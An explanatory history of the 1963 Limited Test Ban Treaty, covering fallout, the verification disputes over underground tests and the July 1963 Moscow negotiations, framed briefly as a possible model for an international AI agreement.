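# The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty: three powers draft, all states are invited, and what this shows for an AI agreement

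## What did the 1963 treaty ban, and who was testing nuclear weapons?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stays within the testing state's borders. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote it in Moscow in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and then opened it to every other state. More than a hundred governments have joined. France, which already had the bomb, and China, which was about to get it, refused. Rival states that want an agreement on artificial intelligence could proceed in the same order, with a few drafting it and the rest joining later.

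### Why governments tested, and what fell out of the sky

A government tests a nuclear weapon mainly to find out whether it works and how big the explosion is. In the 1950s designers could calculate only part of this beforehand, and the designs kept changing. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. Officials also wanted to stay ahead of the other side. As late as April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that the country could gain or keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with a commentary, quotes this argument. The Soviet military put similar pressure on Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader.

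"Environments" means the places where a bomb can go off. According to the United Nations, over the whole era of nuclear testing, crews exploded bombs on towers and barges, under balloons, in tunnels, as deep as 600 metres under water, and on rockets up to 200 miles above the ground.

The fallout from a nuclear test depends on where the bomb goes off. A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms and leaves a mixture of radioactive fragments. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, and the fragments stick to the grains as the cloud cools. The heavier grains fall downwind within hours. A large bomb lifts the finest particles into the stratosphere, where they can circle the globe for months or years before rain brings them down, often on countries that had no part in the test. If the explosion is deep underground, the rock traps nearly all of the radioactive material.

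The Bravo test, which the United States carried out at Bikini atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, local time, made fallout famous. Its designers expected a yield of eight megatons, the force of eight million tons of TNT, but got about 15, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Dangerous fallout covered a far larger area than they had planned for. According to the short official history published with the treaty's text in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the fallout reached the inhabitants of an atoll in the area and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose crew developed radiation sickness. One crew member died, and Burr and Montford have no doubt that radiation played a part. In a separate accident, rain carrying debris from a Soviet hydrogen bomb fell on Japan.

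Strontium-90 worried people who, unlike Bravo's victims, lived far from any test. It is a product of nuclear fission that takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, and the body treats it much like calcium. Fallout lands on grass, cows eat the grass, and the strontium passes into their milk and then into children's bones. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting children's baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 their bodies had absorbed.

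The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health. Its internal studies were less reassuring, especially about strontium-90 in food. The number of people killed by fallout is still uncertain. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by two American health agencies that tentatively linked the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

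Politicians noticed the alarm quickly. Within weeks of Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill in testing. Adlai Stevenson campaigned for a test ban in his 1956 run for US president, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He was talking more about his country's reputation than about strontium. Reputation seems to have moved governments at least as much as the medical evidence did, since the bad publicity, unlike the evidence, was not in dispute.

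### Who had tested by the summer of 1963

Four states had exploded nuclear devices by then. The table's dates of first tests come from the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, and its counts to the end of 1959 come from the *Nuclear Testing Chronology* on the website Atomic Archive. The last column draws on the same chronology and the State Department's history, except for the month the United States resumed atmospheric testing, which comes from *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

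| State | First test | Tests to the end of 1959 | 1960 to mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 194 | Underground tests from September 1961, atmospheric tests from April 1962 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 83 | Tests from 1 September 1961 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 21 | Five at most (its total for the whole decade) |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 0 | Four by April 1961, more later |
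| China | 16 October 1964 | 0 | None |

The gap before September 1961 reflects a moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated over a permanent ban. France had made no promise to stop, and it carried out its first tests during this period. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961. Kimball and Boese count 178 tests by the four powers in 1962, a record for a single year.

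These figures add up to 480 tests: 298 by the three older powers through the end of 1959, France's first four, and 178 in 1962. That sum leaves out the American and Soviet tests of autumn 1961, so the real number by the summer of 1963 was well above 480. A large part of it came from 1962 alone. The exact figure depends slightly on what counts as a test. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which reprints data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists three American explosions for 1945, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the Arms Control Association lists only one.

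China had no bomb yet, but everyone concerned knew it was coming. Mao Zedong and his colleagues had decided on a weapons programme in the mid-1950s, soon after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. Burr and Montford put China and Israel "on the verge" of a nuclear capability in the early 1960s, and China exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed. At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he called this the greatest possible danger.

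### The five articles

The treaty is short. Its preamble calls the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union the "Original Parties", and its articles come to this:

- **Article I:** No party may carry out a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, or anywhere else if the debris crosses its border, and no party may help others to do so.
- **Article II:** An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three Original Parties.
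- **Article III:** Any state may join, and the treaty takes effect once the three Original Parties have ratified it.
- **Article IV:** The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.
- **Article V:** The English and Russian texts have equal authority, and the three Original Parties keep the treaty in their archives.

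Article I bans "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests in the three forbidden environments, so it also rules out peaceful blasts there, such as one to dig a harbour. George Ball, a senior State Department official, explained to Kennedy that without extra controls, nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test.

The treaty is otherwise narrow. Its five articles do not limit how many nuclear weapons a state may build or own. They also do not provide for inspections, because both sides thought their own instruments could already detect tests in these three environments. Underground tests were much harder to identify, because they could be mistaken for earthquakes, and years of argument over inspections had defeated every attempt at a comprehensive ban, which would cover all tests everywhere. The preamble still states the goal of ending all test explosions and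 commits the Original Parties to keep negotiating towards it.

### From the Moscow talks to a treaty in force

Governments had been trying to agree on a test ban since May 1955. The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and ten days later, on 25 July, the negotiators initialled the text, which fixed the wording without yet committing their governments. The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, Dean Rusk, Andrei Gromyko and Lord Home, signed it on 5 August. Other states could sign from 8 August. The United States Senate gave its consent by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and Kennedy ratified the treaty on 7 October. It entered into force on 10 October, when all three governments handed in their ratifications.

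A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and ratifies it to give its final consent to be bound, usually after approval at home. India signed on 8 August, the first day it could, and ratified in October by delivering a formal document to a depositary, a government that receives and records such documents for the other states. For a state that ratified after 10 October, the treaty took effect on the day it delivered its document.

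Many treaties have a single depositary, but this one has three, the Original Parties themselves. This arrangement helped governments that did not recognise each other to join the same treaty. It also means that the depositaries' records can differ. The UK government's list, *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, dates India's ratification to 10 October 1963, while the US government's list, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, dates it to 18 October. Both dates are correct, because India delivered a document in each capital and each government records only what it receives. Chile ratified in London in 1965, but the US list shows only its signature.

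States could sign only until the treaty entered into force. Those that joined later could accede, which means giving final consent without signing first. Kenya, which became independent in December 1963, acceded in June 1965. Other former colonies, such as Fiji and the Bahamas, joined by succession, declaring that they remained bound by Britain's earlier consent. States have the same obligations however they join.

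### How many parties there are

The treaty had 125 parties as of 5 May 2026, according to *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, a record from the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore. The record refers readers to the UN disarmament office for the current list.

Other sources give different totals, mostly because they count parties differently. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) gives 126 because SIPRI counts Taiwan as a party to any agreement it has ratified. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, keeps a separate historical entry for that ratification, which the Republic of China made in May 1964. SIPRI also lists ten states that signed but never ratified, including Algeria, Ethiopia and Portugal, so counting signatories as parties gives an even higher total.

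Much of the remaining difference comes from the age of the sources. Kimball and Boese counted 124 parties in 2003, and Montenegro, which took on the treaty after it separated from Serbia in 2006, would account for the difference. An undated summary on Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, lists 116. The State Department's older table leaves Ukraine and Belarus out of its totals, although both signed in October 1963, on the view that the Soviet signature already covered them.

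The UN cannot settle such questions by itself, because it is not a depositary of this treaty and its database relies on what the three depositary governments report.

A more serious discrepancy concerns China, one of the two powers that refused the treaty. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists China as acceding on 28 February 1991 in its entry *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space*. This is probably a mistake. SIPRI's list of parties, from more than thirty years later, includes Taiwan (the Republic of China) but not mainland China. Washington's list, which runs to 1994, records only the Republic of China's signature and ratification.

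## Why did the talks shrink to three governments and to a partial ban?

By the time diplomats met in Moscow in July 1963, their governments had been negotiating over a test ban for eight years. For most of that time they had sought to ban every kind of test, with foreign inspectors to police the ban, and in 1962 seventeen delegations were discussing it. In Moscow, three powers agreed on a text that still allowed underground tests. The small number of governments is fairly easy to explain, since only a state that tested had any tests to give up. The exemption for underground tests has a longer history, much of which concerns the difficulty of telling them apart from earthquakes.

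### The forums, 1955 to 1962

The talks began in a United Nations subcommittee of five: the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Weapon Test Bans* (2017) dates the start to a Soviet proposal there in 1955. Western governments wanted a test ban only as a step towards wider disarmament. When the subcommittee met in London in 1957, the Soviet delegates offered a two- or three-year halt to testing and agreed to monitoring posts on their own soil, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical disputes. They also accepted a British suggestion that experts study how to check a ban.

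The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with France and Canada still taking part. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, later declassified by the CIA, describes a single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians facing separate Soviet, Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegations. The Americans thought the meeting was meant to find out whether a treaty was possible, while the Soviet side thought a treaty was already coming and sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its scientists.

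When diplomats took over the talks on 31 October 1958, only the three states that had tested nuclear weapons participated. This second Geneva conference lasted until January 1962, and a representative of the UN Secretary-General attended, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of American documents from 1961 to 1963, quotes the Kennedy administration's view in late 1961 that the way to a ban was "through a treaty among the countries that can test nuclear devices". By that standard, France should have been included after its first test in February 1960.

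France had a seat in the next forum, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which opened in Geneva in March 1962, but it never sent a delegate. Robert Martin, an American delegate, recalled the French nameplate moving round the table as the chairmanship rotated, with four empty seats behind it. His account is in a collection of interviews published by ADST, an American oral-history archive for diplomats. The committee had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. China had no seat. Thomas Pickering, then a junior member of the American delegation, remembered that the Soviet Union would not accept the government in Taipei and the United States would not accept the one in Beijing.

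The members of the larger committee left the test ban negotiations to a subcommittee of the same three powers.

### Why Britain was in the room

Alexander Akalovsky, who interpreted for the American delegation, told ADST that Britain took part because it was testing on American sites. That explanation fits 1962, when Britain began testing in Nevada, better than 1958. By 1958 Britain had a test programme in Australia and the Pacific, so it had tests of its own to stop. In return for stopping, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted American information on weapon design. Burr and Montford describe a meeting in August 1958 at which President Eisenhower agreed to supply it, partly to make sure Britain joined a halt in testing.

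Once in the talks, the British spent much of their effort seeking compromises. Their chief scientist drew up the monitoring plan that both sides accepted in 1958, and Macmillan proposed a fixed yearly number of inspections when the talks stalled in 1959. Macmillan also had some leverage, because in early 1962 Kennedy wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for atmospheric tests. Macmillan agreed, but he wanted any announcement tied to a new disarmament initiative.

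James Goodby, who worked on the test ban for the American government, called Macmillan the "unsung hero" of the treaty. When Goodby wanted an idea to reach Kennedy, he gave it to the British embassy, which sent it to London, and Macmillan then put it to the president. Goodby is not a neutral witness, since the ideas were his own. But the State Department summary also describes Kennedy worrying in 1962 about how it would look to reject a British plan with fewer inspections than his own.

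### What the other governments could do from outside

In the autumn of 1961 India won the General Assembly's support for a ban on all tests, with no inspections. The Assembly also backed a treaty with the controls that Britain and the United States wanted, so it could hardly settle the dispute over inspection. It asked the Soviet Union not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it on 30 October. The Assembly's votes mattered more because they could damage governments' reputations. Kennedy's advisers argued repeatedly about what the non-aligned countries would think if the United States resumed testing, and these concerns seem to have delayed American atmospheric tests without preventing them.

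In 1962 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee tried to settle the dispute over inspections by proposing that an international scientific commission, rather than the rival nuclear power, decide which suspicious events to inspect. The Western powers refused. Martin remembered that many of these delegates had expected to finish in six to eight weeks. He thought the abler ones soon learned the technical detail and made useful contributions, but a deal still needed simultaneous decisions in Washington and Moscow.

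### Why a seismograph could mistake a bomb for an earthquake

Instruments in other countries can detect a test in the air by its sound, radio waves and debris. Sound from a test in the sea also travels a long way. A bomb that explodes deep enough underground to trap its debris sends out only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

In mid-1958 scientists had data from just one such test, Rainier, which the United States fired in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the force of 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce seismic waves of comparable size.

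The experts in Geneva relied on one method for telling the two apart:

1. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so when the first wave arrives, the ground should move up at every distant station.
2. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down.
3. A clear downward movement at any station therefore means an earthquake.
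4. If the event is small, the first movement is tiny and the ordinary trembling of the ground can hide it.

That leaves a group of small events that nobody can classify from the instruments, so someone has to go and look. The Western experts also distrusted stations run by the country under suspicion, because a technician could turn an "up" into a "down" by switching a few wires.

The smaller the tests that had to be caught, the more monitoring stations the world needed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that catching 90 per cent of tests down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides agreed to recommend a system similar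 to Penney's, usually called the plan for 170 control posts.

The remaining tenth of events would need inspection, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts did not settle who would work at the posts or who would decide when inspectors could go in. The West wanted inspectors to visit every unexplained event, while the Soviet side wanted each visit decided case by case, with a veto.

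### The Hardtack II mistake

In October 1958, just before the diplomats met, the United States fired another test series, Hardtack II, in Nevada. Two of its underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave useful seismic data. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the experts had been too optimistic (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). The first movement of the ground was harder to read than they had thought, and about twice as many earthquakes as they had estimated resembled an explosion of a given size. The planned network would now reach its 90 per cent mark only at 20 kilotons, unless the Soviet Union accepted many more posts and inspections.

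Within weeks, Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave Congress far more alarming numbers. He testified that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales put the true figure for those two countries at about zero.

Several errors had piled up. Romney counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, where seismologists later found about 7,500. He underrated what a good network could detect. He also underestimated how strongly a nuclear explosion shakes the ground. He seems to have used this relation between seismic magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons:

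*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

By this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for a typical rock at the Nevada site, which puts 4.75 at about 10 kilotons. For the main Soviet site they gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, which puts it at only 2.5 kilotons. The error matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so placing an explosion too low on the magnitude scale overstates the number of earthquakes that look like it.

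Soviet scientists objected, sometimes on the feeble ground that the Americans had used the wrong model of seismograph. Their better argument was that the Americans had included readings taken roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where waves arrive weakly, and that this lowered the average magnitudes. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force had classified its work so highly that several years passed before a review found the mistake. By 1962 new research had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

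By then the new data had already damaged the talks. The conference had adopted four treaty articles in its first 28 meetings, but it adopted none in the next 43. Wadsworth later wrote that the new data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered". Jacobson and Stein suggest that Washington handed over the data without a proposal partly because its own agencies could not have agreed on a reasonable one.

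A second American idea made things worse. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb set off in a very large cavern might send out a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An official panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a treaty was inventing ways to cheat on it. The theory was sound, but the cavern was hard to dig. A ten-kiloton test needed one of about a million cubic metres. When American researchers set out to make a cavity for a 100-ton shot, they budgeted $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

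### Haggling over yearly visits

Since nobody could inspect everything, the two sides began to discuss a yearly quota of inspections. The Americans reasoned that inspectors did not need to visit every doubtful event, because if they could choose a sample, a government planning a secret test could not be sure of escaping inspection. The figure of 20 a year came from sampling the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, although accounts differ on whether the sample was 20 or 30 per cent. Moscow argued that the number was a political matter and that a few visits would deter cheating just as well.

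The figures below are for visits to Soviet territory. They come from Burr and Montford and from Richards and Zavales, except the "7 or 8", which Goodby recalled in the ADST interviews.

| Period | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No agreed figure | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
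| Early 1963 | 7 or 8, with 5 as a private minimum | 2 or 3 |

A misunderstanding about inspections soured the last stage of the talks. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two to four inspections, which he believed Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered in private conversation. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, and his aide confirmed this. Khrushchev had gone from accepting no inspections to accepting three, and felt that the Americans had then increased their demand.

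The two sides had not agreed what an inspection was, although the table makes them look very close by 1963. Goodby and his colleagues asked how large an area a team could search and what it could do there, hoping that generous terms would persuade the Senate to accept five visits. The Soviet negotiators would discuss only their figure of three. Both sides marked possible sites for "black boxes", sealed automatic seismographs that would record without a foreign crew. Washington wanted about seven in the Soviet Union, and Moscow offered three. In any case, the Americans did not regard the boxes as a replacement for inspectors.

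Better seismology might not have brought the two sides to agreement, because both governments also cared about what inspectors would see while travelling. Eisenhower liked inspection partly because it would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society. Khrushchev feared this, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

### A halt without a treaty

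None of the three powers was testing while their diplomats argued. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March 1958, days after finishing a large series of tests, and Eisenhower dismissed it as a gimmick. In August he offered to stop testing for a year from the opening of the Geneva talks if the Soviet Union did too. All three powers tested heavily in the weeks before the talks opened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he chose not to.

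The moratorium had no inspectors and no treaty behind it, yet it lasted nearly three years. When the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, it cited French testing and the crisis over Berlin, but the new series was its largest yet, which showed that it had begun preparing long before. The American laboratories, by contrast, had not even had permission to buy cable, in case that looked like preparation for a test. "They had spit in our eye three times," Kennedy said after the third Soviet explosion, and he ordered underground tests to resume.

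The experience made the United States less willing to accept promises without verification. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests until the parties agreed on a control system. The United States and Britain refused. Khrushchev had already rejected two Western offers to ban atmospheric tests, one from Eisenhower in April 1959 and one from the American and British governments in September 1961. Both sides had therefore proposed some form of partial ban, but they disagreed about whether underground tests should also stop before a control system was agreed.

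### Two drafts, and then one

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted two complete treaty texts to the Geneva committee and invited the Soviet Union to choose between them. Goodby and Pickering had written most of the shorter one that summer, going through five drafts with the British before showing it to the Pentagon.

The longer draft banned all tests. It provided for a quota of inspections, with the number left blank, and an International Scientific Commission of fifteen states that would set technical standards and build and staff new stations. The shorter draft contained nearly the same ban as the final treaty, with no control system, organisation or moratorium on underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected the longer draft because inspectors might spy and the shorter one because it allowed underground tests.

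The Cuban missile crisis two months later made both leaders keener on an agreement, but they continued to disagree about inspections. Richards and Zavales judge that by the spring of 1963 Kennedy also could not have won the necessary two-thirds of the Senate for a comprehensive ban, even if Moscow had agreed to as many inspections as the United States proposed.

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that talks would soon open in Moscow. He still described their aim as a comprehensive treaty, and he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev later called the speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for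 the first time he did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. American officials welcomed the idea the next day. After that, the 1962 draft needed only modest changes in Moscow.

Leaving out underground tests removed the main reason for inspectors, because each government could watch for the other kinds of test with its own instruments. Both sides accepted the risk that they would miss some tests. An American panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, had warned in 1962 that tests in outer space or in inland waters would be hard to detect.

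The change probably also mattered to states outside the talks, though this is inferred from the drafts and the drafters did not give it as a reason. Under the comprehensive plans, a new member would have joined an organisation with a budget, a staff and inspection powers, and might have had to host a control post. A Soviet plan of 1960 placed seven posts in Australia and two in Africa. One Pentagon study estimated that 21 posts in the Soviet Union would cost one to five billion dollars, a figure officials soon withdrew as inflated. Under the short draft, members would have no organisation to pay for and no foreign team to admit, so a country that had never planned a nuclear test would give up almost nothing by joining.

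### A first step, or the wrong treaty?

Hans Bethe, a physicist who had advised Eisenhower on the test ban, regretted the lack of a comprehensive ban but supported the treaty as a useful first step. Kennedy saw it similarly. On this view, the three governments banned the tests they could agree to ban, which stopped most of the fallout, and could negotiate a full ban when detection and relations had improved.

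Burr and Montford also credit the treaty with a large gain for public health, but they see "a deeper failure" in it. Its supporters had wanted a comprehensive ban to slow the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons, but the partial ban made underground testing routine. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. The American military had supported the treaty on the condition that the country maintain a vigorous underground testing programme. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and favoured a ban, thought this "a very heavy price".

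The critics seem right about the arms race, but Kennedy and Khrushchev probably could not have signed a broader ban in July 1963. Moscow would not admit as many inspectors as the Senate wanted, and the Senate might have rejected a broader ban even if it had. If there was a missed chance, it probably came in the spring of 1960. The United States had proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union had agreed on condition that smaller ones also stopped for a time. The leaders were due to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. But on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

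Neither side knew how strict that limit was. The Americans believed it would allow explosions of up to 19 or 20 kilotons, but it would have allowed about 2.5 kilotons at the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing.

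## How did three governments agree a text in eleven days?

The Moscow talks of 15 to 25 July 1963 were quick, partly because the Western draft of August 1962 left little to write. On the second day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted several of its provisions almost unchanged. Much of the later argument was about governments that were not at the talks.

Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, led the American delegation. He had first negotiated in the Kremlin in 1941, when he and Lord Beaverbrook met Stalin to discuss how to win the war. Lord Hailsham, a lawyer who was also Britain's science minister, led the British. Khrushchev presided on the first day and then left the work to Gromyko. On most days a drafting committee met first, and the three delegation leaders then dealt with whatever it had not settled.

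The detailed accounts of these sessions are telegrams from the American delegation, which paraphrase Soviet and British remarks. From the British side there are Harold Macmillan's statements in Parliament and the recollections of Duncan Wilson, a Foreign Office official on the British delegation. Even Wilson's recollections come through an American friend, Barnett, who recorded them in *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* after a day with him in the country. From the Soviet side there is Khrushchev's closing letter to Kennedy, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), but its opening is mostly courtesies. Accounts of Soviet motives are therefore partly guesswork, mainly by Americans.

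### No inspectors, and no France

Khrushchev received Harriman and Hailsham in his Kremlin office at three o'clock on 15 July, and they talked for more than three hours. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev proposed discussing a test ban, a non-aggression pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty. Khrushchev joked that they might settle all four before dinner.

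Khrushchev then withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections a year. The Soviet Union would not accept even one, although it would still take the black boxes. Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to use inspectors as spies. Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

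Harriman saw no point in arguing. He and Hailsham said that their governments would have preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a three-environment ban as a first step. They had brought four scientists and offered to have them meet Soviet colleagues to narrow the disagreement about seismology. Khrushchev declined, since a three-environment ban did not depend on resolving that disagreement.

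The two sides then exchanged drafts, and the shorter Soviet text named France. Hailsham objected that France was not represented and that he did not see how anyone could secure its agreement. Harriman added that it would be very embarrassing to discuss the document without the French. Khrushchev gave way immediately, agreeing that it would be tactless to settle the matter in France's absence and saying he had put France in the draft only to draw attention to the problem. According to the State Department's summary of an earlier telegram, he agreed to drop France as an original signatory once Harriman had accepted that it was important for France to join later.

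This was probably the most important change of the first day. The treaty could take effect only after all the original parties had ratified it, so if France had been one of them, President de Gaulle could have blocked it by not ratifying.

Khrushchev attached a reservation about French nuclear testing, which he refused to define. The treaty would bind the three governments whatever France did, and its text would not mention the reservation, but the Soviet government might "return to this question later". The Soviet reaction would depend partly on whether France tested underground or in the atmosphere.

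Harriman then asked about China. Khrushchev looked round the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. He also played down a Chinese bomb, saying that exploding a device was different from producing weapons, and that so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to build up a stock of them.

By 18 July Harriman suggested, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, that Khrushchev wanted the treaty because he hoped almost every government would join and leave China isolated, particularly among the poorer countries whose support Moscow and Peking were competing for. That would also explain Khrushchev's interest in France, since China would look less isolated if a Western power refused too. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should be persuaded to join. Harriman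 still considered the theory too nebulous to affect his tactics.

Other remarks also suggest that worry about China was a Soviet motive. Wilson named it as one of three, along with saving money and a real wish for better relations. At a reception on 22 July, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that Moscow needed the treaty so that, when China exploded its first bomb, "we will have a basis on which to call them to account". A note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for 24 July records her comment. These remarks don't prove what Khrushchev thought, but Zhukov and Mrs Gromyko were speaking to Americans before the treaty was finished and had no obvious reason to invent the worry.

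### Peaceful explosions

On 16 July Gromyko went through the Western draft. He accepted its ban on underground explosions whose debris crosses a border, its ban on helping other states to test, and its requirement of ratification. He objected to its exception for peaceful explosions and its right to withdraw.

The exception was in Article II of the Western draft. Its simpler part let a party set off a nuclear explosion for a peaceful purpose if all three founders agreed. Gromyko said that the treaty already allowed underground explosions and that a further exception would make it look weaker to the public. Hailsham replied that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests, so it would allow peaceful explosions everywhere without anyone's permission. Gromyko pointed out that a state could still carry out peaceful explosions underground. Hailsham did not think that was enough, because a large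 engineering project would release debris into the air. Harriman reported all this in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*.

Washington was already prepared to give up the exception. In a telegram of 16 July, it approved Harriman's plan to trade the exception for an adequate withdrawal clause, on the understanding that the parties might restore it later by amendment. A second telegram told him to try first to keep the simpler part, because that would help in Congress. Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, of 17 July, that he had tried this and failed. That afternoon he told Gromyko he believed the United States could drop the exception if the Soviet Union accepted a withdrawal clause. When Gromyko produced such a clause the next day, he said he assumed the exception was gone.

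The concession risked opposition in Washington. John McCone, the director of the CIA, warned on 21 July that outlawing peaceful explosions would almost certainly turn the Atomic Energy Commission against the treaty, according to his own note in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). He wanted a way to reopen the subject, and Harriman obtained a modest one the next day. Harriman told Gromyko that the United States had considered a new canal across Panama, and that Khrushchev had just been describing Soviet plans for canals and for reversing a river's flow. Gromyko agreed that a party could propose an amendment for such projects and that Moscow would consider it, but he did not promise to accept it.

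Because the treaty had no exception for peaceful explosions, Article I had to cover them too, so it included the phrase "any other nuclear explosion". On 23 July, when the wording was already settled, officials in Washington worried that opponents could read the phrase as a ban on using nuclear weapons in war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for that day records their discussion. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought the reading far-fetched, but George Ball, his deputy, feared that some Americans and perhaps some Germans would believe it. By 24 July Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was willing to prolong the talks by two days to get the phrase changed.

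The delegation in Moscow had already considered the problem and found no better wording. Its lawyers and a British legal expert agreed that the article did not legally apply to war. Harriman had permission not to raise the subject if doing so would seriously complicate his task, and he did not raise it. Rusk then decided the issue mattered more than he had thought, because senators were going to examine every phrase. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he instructed Harriman to tell Gromyko, in a "casual, informative fashion", that the treaty did not affect self-defence. If Gromyko disagreed, the signing arrangements would have to wait.

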